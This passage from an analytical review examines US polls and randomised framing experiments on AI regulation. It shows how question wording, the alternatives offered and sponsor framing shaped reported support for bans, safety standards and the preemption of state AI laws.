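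The highest figure, 78%, is also partly due to a weak alternative. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users and gave no reason to prefer this. The institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this question contained no argument against the standards. Only 8% chose no regulation, whereas 19% chose the focus on AI opportunity, which at least promised quicker development.

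The AI Policy Institute's other polls have similar results. In *New Polling*, voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8% in closely contested House districts and by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races. These figures confirm that very few voters choose no regulation when the alternative is guardrails. But the same organisation offered much the same choice, so the results are not independent evidence of how voters would answer a different question.

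The institute reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. This is reassuring about the institute's procedures, but both organisations use opt-in panels, so the check could have missed an error they share.

### The same ban with different alternatives

The largest swing in the survey came from changing the alternative to a ban. Two of the institute's questions described, in almost identical terms, a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research had shown that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards.

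Voters could produce this 42-point difference without changing their minds. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the only alternative is no regulation, but reject it when standards are an option. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban in the first but not in the second. The institute interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of the unregulated alternative. Campaigners on opposite sides could still cite the survey to report that nearly two-thirds of voters, or only a fifth, would ban more powerful AI.

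The institute's questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, work the same way. Each question included an identically worded option to ban new data centres in the respondent's community.

| Option | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban more powerful AI for now | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
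| Ban more powerful AI for now | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Ban new local data centres | Allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban new local data centres | Allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Adding guardrails cut support for the data-centre ban by 19 points and raised the share who would allow the centres by 26 points, with the other 7 points coming from people who had been unsure. The guardrails would apply to the AI systems, not the buildings, so they would not address noise, water use or electricity prices. About one voter in five therefore seems to have opposed a local data centre at least partly because AI was unregulated. But the guardrails also included possible job protections, such as retraining for workers, and the survey cannot separate their appeal from that of safety rules.

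The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates these results by claiming "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails. When the alternative was a ban, 47% supported the data centre with guardrails. The majority comes from another question, in which 73% preferred a data centre with guardrails to one without, but people could not reject both.

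The same problem affects the release's claim that large majorities in both parties "would accept" a local data centre with guardrails. When both options allowed the data centre, 72% of Democrats chose the one with guardrails. When the alternative was a ban, Democrats split 44% to 44%, while Republicans preferred the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%.

### National security and party

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats on several questions that referred to national security. Among Republicans, 65% supported having government experts test for national-security risks, compared with 56% of Democrats. Similarly, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported restrictions on sharing AI technology with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for AI companies.

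The national-security testing question stood out for its low support among Democrats, 64% of whom supported a formal safety review and 72% a law requiring companies to test their models. Republicans' support for national-security testing was no higher than their support for the formal review (66%), and lower than their support for the law (72%). These results don't show that the national-security wording wins over Republicans who would otherwise oppose oversight.

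The wording alone doesn't explain that either. The question that contrasted safety review with AI opportunity also mentioned national security, cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, by 74% to 62%. Only 5% of Democrats approved of Trump, so they may have disliked giving his administration's experts a role in testing. But they supported the formal review at almost the same rate as Republicans, even though the question attributed it to White House officials.

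Each party had only about 340 or 350 respondents. After a rough allowance for weighting, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 10 points, so the 9-point gap on national-security testing could be chance. A survey experiment that mentioned national security to only half of the Republicans would show more clearly whether mentioning it persuades them.

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls, but its published results contain wider gaps. When asked to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a 17-point gap. No regulation was the choice of 11% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. The parties were close on many of the proposals for standards and testing, but further apart on prohibition.

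### Stopping or slowing down

When polls offer both options, more Americans favor slowing AI development than stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September survey that gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

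A pause on AI looks far more popular when people can support it without giving up an option they prefer. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proven it safe. That is about twice the share who chose a fairly similar proposal in Quinnipiac's poll. However, the polls were nearly a year apart, and "proven" sets a higher bar than Quinnipiac's "evaluated". The institute's campaigning is also a reason to examine its questions closely.

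The question format probably explains much of the difference. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third supported both the pause and slow development. Quinnipiac made people who supported both choose one, and many presumably chose to slow down. The AI Policy Institute's results on a temporary ban fit this explanation.

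An earlier poll, AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, offered voters four approaches, from a pause on the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. Mandatory standards, with a government board that would have to certify new models before release, were chosen by 80%, so at most 20% chose the pause. A pause therefore seems to be acceptable to a majority of Americans but the first choice of a minority, perhaps between a fifth and a third. Acceptance is more relevant if lawmakers are considering only a pause, while first choices are more relevant if they could pass standards instead.

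Supporting a call to "slow down" also commits people to less than supporting a ban. Someone could support it and want a tax on computing power, a licensing system or simply more caution from the companies. Opinions about the present pace don't specify a remedy either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll thought the pace too fast, while 27% thought it about right and 8% thought it too slow.

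Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Still, 63% answered "too quickly", almost the same share as in AP-NORC's poll, which didn't offer that option. The shares for "about right" (19%) and "too slowly" (2%) were lower than in AP-NORC's poll. People with no firm view may tend to choose "about right" when they can't say they are unsure, although opinion could also have shifted in the seven months between the polls.

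Proposals for independent standards get some of the highest support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. By comparison, 65% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported a formal review before release.

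The word "independent" is only one possible explanation for this difference of more than 20 points. People who distrust both politicians and technology companies might well prefer a reviewer who belongs to neither. But the AI Policy Institute also told its respondents that the review could create red tape and give officials too much control, and it let them answer "not sure". It surveyed likely voters, while Verasight surveyed adults in general. Any of these differences could have lowered support in the institute's poll.

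Verasight's own results provide a better comparison because they come from one survey. Support was 89% for independent review and 80% for giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. Review without the power to stop a release is a weaker proposal, and about one adult in ten seems to have supported the review but not that power. A poll with a question only about "review" would miss this difference.

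### Whether the negative mood depends on the question

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all based on probability samples, to see whether the public's general view of AI depends on how pollsters ask. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the ratio varied widely. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, or nearly six to one. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, or less than two to one.

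These two polls found almost the same negative share, so nearly all the difference is in the positive share. Pew offered a middle answer, equally concerned and excited, and 37% chose it. Gallup also found only 9% with a positive view when it offered a middle answer. Many people who lean towards optimism when they must choose a side may prefer a middle answer. But Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about effects on daily life, and a person can expect AI to be useful and still worry about it.

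A change in Pew's wording also makes the trend over time slightly harder to interpret. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concern outweighed excitement by only about two to one. The question then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, with speech and picture recognition as examples. Pew now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without a definition. People's views have very probably become more negative, but the new wording may have contributed to the measured shift, since it no longer mentions a fairly unthreatening example like speech recognition.

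Two polls in 2023 found opposite results on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Elsey and Moss report that 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. In a Rethink Priorities survey three months later, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Elsey and Moss could not identify the cause of the difference, but they point out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. The Rethink Priorities survey also offered more gradations of good and harm, so fewer people may have chosen the middle. Its respondents came from an online research platform and may have been more comfortable with technology than the general public, even after statistical adjustment.

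People's optimism or pessimism about AI also doesn't reliably predict which policies they support. Rethink Priorities' respondents were optimistic on balance, yet about half supported a pause and 70% supported an FDA-like agency. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one, but 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Evidently, many people who do not expect AI to harm the country still want more regulation.

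## Opposite poll results on blocking state AI laws

Some members of Congress want to stop American states from regulating AI. Some versions of the plan would replace state laws with federal rules, and others would put nothing in their place.

Blocking state AI laws is usually called preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes it from a moratorium, which pauses the states' authority for a limited time and requires no federal standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium. It would have barred enforcement of most state AI laws without supplying a federal replacement (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Senate rejected it by 99 to 1, but by November Republican leaders were considering a similar measure for the annual defence bill.

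Three organisations with a stake in the outcome polled voters that month. TechNet, a network of technology executives that wants a single national policy, had the polling company Morning Consult do the interviews for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has warned against preemption, used a YouGov poll for *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published its results in *National AI Toplines* (2025).

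| Sponsor and sample | Key phrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet: 1,978 registered voters, 22–24 November | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | National 71%, states 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies: about 1,000 people, November | Adding to "a military spending bill" a provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% |
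| Demand Progress: 2,257 likely voters, 24–25 November | Whether states "should be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence" | Allowed 52%, not allowed 35%, unsure 12% |

TechNet's poll had no "don't know" option, which made its majority larger but can't explain the opposite results. Even if every unsure respondent had sided with blocking state laws, support would have reached only 43% in the Institute for Family Studies poll and 47% in the Demand Progress poll.

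### How TechNet reached 71%, then 75%

Neither of TechNet's options mentioned blocking state laws. A respondent could want a national policy and still want to keep state laws, or could take a "development policy" to mean a plan for building up the industry. The alternative sounded like fifty sets of obligations at once, and the poll offered no option for federal and state rules together. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 73% of 1,022 voters wanted both levels of government to regulate AI.

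The questions before the choice also favoured a national policy. TechNet first asked voters how concerning it was that China could be winning the AI race, then whether a single national standard was important for giving companies clear rules and keeping the country competitive. On the second question, 69% agreed that the standard was important. Anyone who agreed and then chose the fifty state policies would have seemed to contradict themselves.

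TechNet then asked each voter twelve more questions before repeating the choice. It asked how concerned they were that a "fragmented system" of state laws would make it harder to beat China. It also asked whether they agreed that fifty changing sets of laws would burden small companies, that fragmented rules would weaken the response to national security threats, and that a single standard would stop adversaries from exploiting security gaps. TechNet presented the case for the states in one sentence, in which unnamed "others" said federal regulation was too slow and states should lead the way. Before repeating the question, TechNet noted that people sometimes change their minds during a survey. This time 75% chose the national policy.

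The one-sided series of arguments therefore had a fairly small effect. The net shift of 4 points equals about one in seven of the people who had first chosen the states. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had used the same method in June with 2,065 voters and a shorter series, and support rose from 71% to 76%. Both times, support was already nearly as high before the arguments began. The arguments may not account for all of the 4 or 5 points, because TechNet had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing them. Some people may have switched simply because the introduction invited them to.

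In its November summary, TechNet led with the 75% and left out the 71%. It also didn't mention that the 75% came after voters had been given a series of arguments, although its June summary had introduced the 76% with the words "After learning about AI development laws". TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), the press release for the November poll, repeats the omission.

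TechNet changed the meaning of another result by dropping the word "national". It reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but those voters had agreed with a statement about "national security standards". A voter might well think that defending the country is a federal job and still want the state to set security rules for AI in its hospitals. The statement also included the claim that these authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities, and some people may have agreed mainly with that.

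The press release also said that Americans preferred Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities", to lead on AI policy. In the poll question behind this claim, 49% chose Congress, but the options were Congress, the president and "someone else", so respondents could not choose the states.

In the November series, about half of the voters saw the statement that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the whole country, and the rest saw a version that said "large states like California or Texas" instead. Of those who saw the general wording, 17% disagreed, compared with 23% of those who saw the named states. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points before weighting, so the difference is probably real if TechNet assigned the statements at random, which it doesn't specify. Naming the two states seems to have made the argument for a national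 standard slightly less persuasive, perhaps because some people like what those states do.

### What the opponents left out

The Institute for Family Studies did not mention a federal replacement or the cost of conflicting state laws in its poll. Respondents who would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules could not say so. Others may have objected to using a defence bill for an unrelated purpose.

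However, the defence bill probably accounts for little of the opposition. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a June poll in which 763 voters were asked about legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years", with no mention of another bill. Opposition was 55%, with 18% in favour and 27% unsure, almost the same as in November. "Ten years" may have put off about as many people as the defence bill did, but the simpler explanation is that most opponents disliked the idea of blocking states.

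The Institute for Family Studies also concluded that Americans like innovation, but not enough to let it threaten their families and communities. Its November question on preemption didn't mention innovation or families, so the result cannot show how people weigh one against the other. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) offers the full methodology only on request, and the sample size of 1,000 comes from a later publication.

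Demand Progress also left out both points when it first asked about state laws. It too had primed voters with earlier questions, asking whether they trusted AI companies to prioritise safety (70% did not) and whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% said yes).

Later in the survey, Demand Progress did ask about federal standards. Given a choice between a single national standard that states could not exceed and a federal minimum that states could add to, 34% of voters chose the single standard and 53% the minimum. Another question included the argument that blocking state rules would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements. Even then, 31% agreed that a federal standard would justify stopping the states, while 56% would still let them add their own rules.

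The share who would stop the states did not rise from its original 35%, but this gives opponents of preemption only weak evidence that a federal replacement wouldn't win people over. Both options now included federal rules, so people who wanted them no longer had to give up state laws to get them. The survey had also just asked voters three questions about a fight between Republicans and Democrats over the defence bill. And only 1,468 people answered the last question, about a third fewer than at the start. Demand Progress doesn't explain the drop, but the number falls steadily from one question to the next, as it would if people were abandoning the survey. Those who stayed may have cared more about politics.

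The problem of conflicting laws does appear in *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Morning Consult interviewed 1,800 registered voters for it in December 2025, less than a month after its poll for TechNet. It found that 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", 24% said the law should prohibit this "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations", and 18% were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 70% favoured the states, compared with 29% in the TechNet poll.

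A difference between polling companies therefore can't explain the reversal. But the questions were very different, and The Tech Oversight Project's was hardly neutral. It came after questions about Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and a White House dinner for technology leaders, and it began with a reminder that President Trump had recently signed an order restricting state AI laws. The reason given for state laws was about residents, while the reason given for blocking them was about convenience for companies. An argument that conflicting laws hurt small start-ups might have won more support for blocking them.

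Other opponents used even more loaded descriptions. In Common Sense Media's poll, 59% opposed a ten-year block on state AI rules in the budget bill, but 81% agreed with a statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 81% figure is much less informative because hardly anyone wants to force people to sit on the sidelines, and some people tend to agree with any statement.

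The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports polls in the districts of two members of Congress who drafted a preemption bill together. In the California district, 56% opposed their representative's efforts to "weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic risk, as did 63% in the Massachusetts district. Supporters of the bill would dispute the word "weaken". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws for three years, but the group's press release doesn't mention this limit.

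### How both majorities can be real

More neutral surveys support part of TechNet's conclusion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel, interviewed in February and March. Of these, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% thought state governments should, and 33% were not sure. Among those who picked a side, 78% chose the federal government, a larger share than in either of TechNet's November questions. But wanting the federal government to take the lead does not necessarily mean wanting it to block state laws.

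The preference for federal leadership is harder to see when a poll lists Congress and the president separately. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% wanted state governments to, 24% wanted Congress to and 11% wanted the president to. Congress and the president together drew 35%, more than either the industry or the states.

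The AI Policy Institute asked the most useful question in June 2026, because it offered a middle position. Half of likely voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation". Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not allow states to regulate AI, and 14% were not sure.

These answers suggest that the same voters could produce both majorities if people in the middle group oppose blocking state laws now but would choose a national policy over fifty state policies.

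| View in June 2026 | Share | Block state laws now? | National policy or 50 state policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate until Congress acts | 50% | Oppose | National |
| States may set their own rules | 20% | Oppose | States |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | Support | National |
| Not sure | 14% | Not sure | Has to guess |

If asked about blocking state laws, 70% of these people would be opposed and 16% in favour. If asked to choose between a national policy and fifty state policies, 66% would choose the national policy and 20% the state policies, with 14% undecided. If the undecided then had to pick and split evenly, the result would be 73% to 27%, very close to TechNet's original 71% to 29%. The match with the Institute for Family Studies is looser, mainly because more of its respondents were unsure.

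The November polls show the same pattern among Republicans. TechNet found that 76% of registered Republicans wanted a single national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters opposed blocking state laws by 43% to 25%. Many people probably held both views, which don't conflict if they are still waiting for a national policy.

The AI Policy Institute added the first two groups and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority, temporarily or permanently. TechNet could add the first and third groups and claim that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts. The second claim is weaker because the middle option didn't specify whether existing state laws would lapse or how strong the federal law would have to be, and some people may have chosen it just because it sounded like a compromise. Demand Progress's results suggest that many voters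 want states to be able to add rules even after Congress acts.

This uncertainty matters for the bills now under discussion. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Voters who said "until Congress passes federal legislation" might see this as the law they had in mind, or might think it gives up too much. Neither TechNet's 75% nor the Institute for Family Studies' 57% shows which view they would take.

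### Why the comparison is not an experiment

The polls differ in too many ways to measure how much any one phrase matters. TechNet interviewed registered voters and Demand Progress likely voters. The sponsors asked different questions beforehand, offered different answer choices and gave different reasons. Some interviews took place before Trump's executive order and others after. "Block" and "a single national policy" also describe different proposals, so even a perfect measurement of the gap in support would not isolate the effect of wording, although "block" may well sound worse.

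Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised experiment for the Institute for Family Studies that tested politicians' positions instead of question wording. They told each voter about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions, such as supporting limits on state AI laws, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the states that Trump won most heavily, supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates, even among Republican-leaning voters. In states he lost heavily, Republican-leaning voters favoured Republican candidates who supported it. National figures on preemption may therefore hide large regional differences.

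A direct test would ask about blocking state AI laws in four versions, randomly varying whether the question says that federal safety rules would replace those laws and whether it says that companies currently face conflicting requirements. With 2,000 respondents, researchers could compare the 1,000 who read about federal rules with the 1,000 who did not, and make the same comparison for conflicting requirements, each with a margin of error of about 4.4 points before weighting. If mentioning federal rules turned a majority against blocking into a majority in favour, most of the difference between these polls' results would be due to the proposal described rather than the wording.

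## Experiments that describe AI as a benefit or a danger

Campaigns for AI rules usually describe what AI might do before asking for a rule. Campaigners might expect an alarming description to raise support for oversight, and companies might hope a positive one lowers it. Several research teams have tested these effects by randomly assigning people to read different texts about AI, a form of emphasis framing. But most measured views of AI more thoroughly than support for particular rules.

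### One sentence and a picture

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, with a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation. Some participants read a "social progress" text, which said that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read a "Pandora's box" text, which said that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The remaining participants saw both texts or neither.

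Participants then rated their support for developing AI, for publicly funding AI research and for banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a 0-to-4 scale of support for AI. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither.

The gap between the hopeful and frightening texts was 0.18 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11 before weighting. Neither text significantly changed opinion compared with no text. Each difference was 0.09 points, with a margin of about 0.12, so either text might have moved opinion by as much as 0.2 points or not at all.

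Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, household robots, or the machine villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or to see no pictures. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret them without a text. The pictures did seem to matter in combination with a text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful text came with the virtual assistants and lowest (2.22) when the frightening text came with the film villains. However, these are the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each, so chance has probably exaggerated the gap.

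These results are weak evidence about support for oversight. One of the three questions asked about banning AI, which is a drastic form of oversight, but Bingaman and colleagues did not report its results separately. All participants also read Monmouth University's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may already have unsettled them and reduced the effect of the frightening text. Few people in 2020 had used anything like today's AI systems, so the same wording might have a different effect now.

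### A whole article

In May 2024, three researchers used much longer texts in a university-funded experiment with about 3,000 Americans from an opt-in panel. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and another read one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. The benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write well. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

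| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected effects on jobs, health and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant fall | +0.21 |

The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error. The effect on regulation was smaller and less certain than the others, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 0.37 points. The risks article also raised agreement by 0.31 points with the statement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That statement is close to the idea behind safety testing, but it leaves out who would enforce it.

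The comparison with the control group has a weakness because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the people in the control group. This affects the comparison between the two articles less, because the same rule applied to both.

Each article also combined several arguments, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds. A full article on AI's risks may slightly raise the importance people attach to regulation, but campaigners can't learn from this experiment whether to write about surveillance or schools.

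### AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about a more specific kind of regulation. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, with funding from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither.

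Both texts had large effects on beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text on energy savings raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the text on electricity use lowered it by 29.4 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, falling by 4.2 points after the text on savings and rising by 5.4 points after the text on electricity use.

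Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is thin. The effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1 point, and they acknowledge in their results that it is not statistically significant. For the text on electricity use, the plausible range is from almost no effect to a rise of about 11 points. That result is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. They registered their predictions in advance, so the test is legitimate, but the usual two-sided test would narrowly miss the 5% threshold (p ≈ 0.054).

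The text on energy savings had a clearer effect on support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling, raising it by 15.4 points. The text on electricity use, which was about AI in general, lowered support for the subsidies by only 6.3 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the energy-savings text had a larger effect because it was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. A message may therefore change support more for a policy that addresses exactly the benefit or harm it describes. For example, an argument about electricity use gives people a reason to want environmental rules, but not safety tests for AI models.

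Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the text attributed its claims to a scientist or to a news article. This made almost no difference to support for either policy.

### What politicians might say about jobs

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), was about work. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Each person was randomly given one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third was balanced and promised to do both.

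Of those who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows percentage-point changes from these figures.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

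Each effect on demand for intervention has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the pessimistic statement almost certainly had some effect. But "intervene" is vague enough that someone who wanted subsidies for AI companies and someone who wanted to shut them down could both answer yes. The statements also included policy promises, so people may have responded to the promise of protection as well as to the prediction of job losses.

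Battiston and colleagues then let people choose any number of nine specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, for redistribution and for education, by similar amounts, though the evidence for the effect on technology company constraints was borderline. Since a politician's praise for AI and a politician's warning about it had similar effects, the description of AI probably didn't cause them. Perhaps reading any statement about AI policy made people readier to choose policies from a list.

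The tone did affect support for some policies. People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to support taxing robots than people who read the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points. As in the environmental experiment, the clearest effects were on policies closely tied to the message's content.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to act. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition, which is still discouraging for campaigners. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, and the researchers couldn't trace those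 signatures to the statements.

### Advice for advocates from surveys and group discussions

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for advocates who want the public to see bias in AI as a social problem. The institute, a nonprofit that researches how to communicate about social issues, recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It also recommends explaining that people are involved at every stage and that AI can "echo" society's biases. The guide draws on survey experiments, group discussions and interviews, which provide evidence of very different strength.

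The survey experiments are the strongest evidence. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the FrameWorks Institute randomly assigned 7,867 American adults from opt-in sources to read one of 32 short texts or none. Some texts improved people's understanding. One that used the "echo" metaphor and described how powerful people control AI raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%, compared with reading nothing. The version that mentioned bias but not power raised it by 1.75%, which was not significant.

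With 32 texts and at least five outcomes for each, chance alone would produce about eight significant results. The institute sometimes also considered results significant only at the 10% level, but it did not usually base recommendations on them alone.

The surveys also asked about specific policies, such as independent audits of companies' AI training data and a new federal department of AI. But the graphs that the institute published to support its recommendations show only changes in understanding, so they are not evidence that the recommended wording raises support for any rule. Because many of the texts also included explicit calls for regulation, even a rise in support would not show that the explanation of AI had caused it.

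The group discussions were far smaller and had no control group. In August 2023, the institute held six online sessions with six people each. After reading the recommended definition, participants began to talk about AI as a technology that humans could direct. In the discussions and in separate interviews, people who had worried about an AI takeover seemed reassured to read that AI is not conscious. These conversations are useful for learning how people reason and which phrases confuse them. But the sessions included only 36 people, who heard one another's answers, so researchers cannot tell from them how often the definition would have this effect or whether it would change anyone's view of a law.

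If the definition does calm fears of an AI takeover, it suits the FrameWorks Institute, which wants to turn people's attention from such fears to discrimination in policing, health care and child welfare. A campaign for rules to prevent loss of control over AI might weaken its own case by using it.

### A changed view of AI and a changed view of a rule

Only some of these studies measured support for a named policy and reported the effect. Brodeur and colleagues did so for environmental regulation and subsidies, and Battiston and colleagues for a list of economic policies. In the 2024 experiment with news articles, participants rated only how important federal regulation was, without seeing any rule described. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) measured support for AI policies in one of three large experiments, but *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports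 only the effects on how people judged AI's risks and benefits.

In experiments that measured both, people's views of AI changed much more than their views of regulation. In the experiment with news articles, the risks article changed readers' ratings of the importance of regulation about a quarter as much as it changed their expectations of AI, on scales of the same length. In the environmental experiment, the text on electricity use changed support for regulation about a fifth as much as it changed beliefs about the environment. A campaign that tests only whether an advertisement worries people could therefore greatly overestimate how much support it will win for a bill.

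People can become more worried about AI without wanting a new rule, for example because they distrust the government or would rather see companies sued. Others may already have wanted the rule. People who view AI more favourably may also still want rules, just as people who find cars useful still want speed limits. That may be why the article on AI's benefits made people more favourable to the technology but did not significantly reduce how important they thought regulation was.

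In a survey without an experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who knew more about AI. But these people may have differed from others in many other ways, so this kind of comparison cannot show how much support would rise if a campaign made everyone else more worried.

In a study of parents, one message affected some outcomes and not others. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, told 993 American parents of teenagers about research in which AI helped students with writing and language tasks. They also told a randomly chosen half about an experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. Of the parents who received this warning, 57%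 would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who did not receive it. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points.

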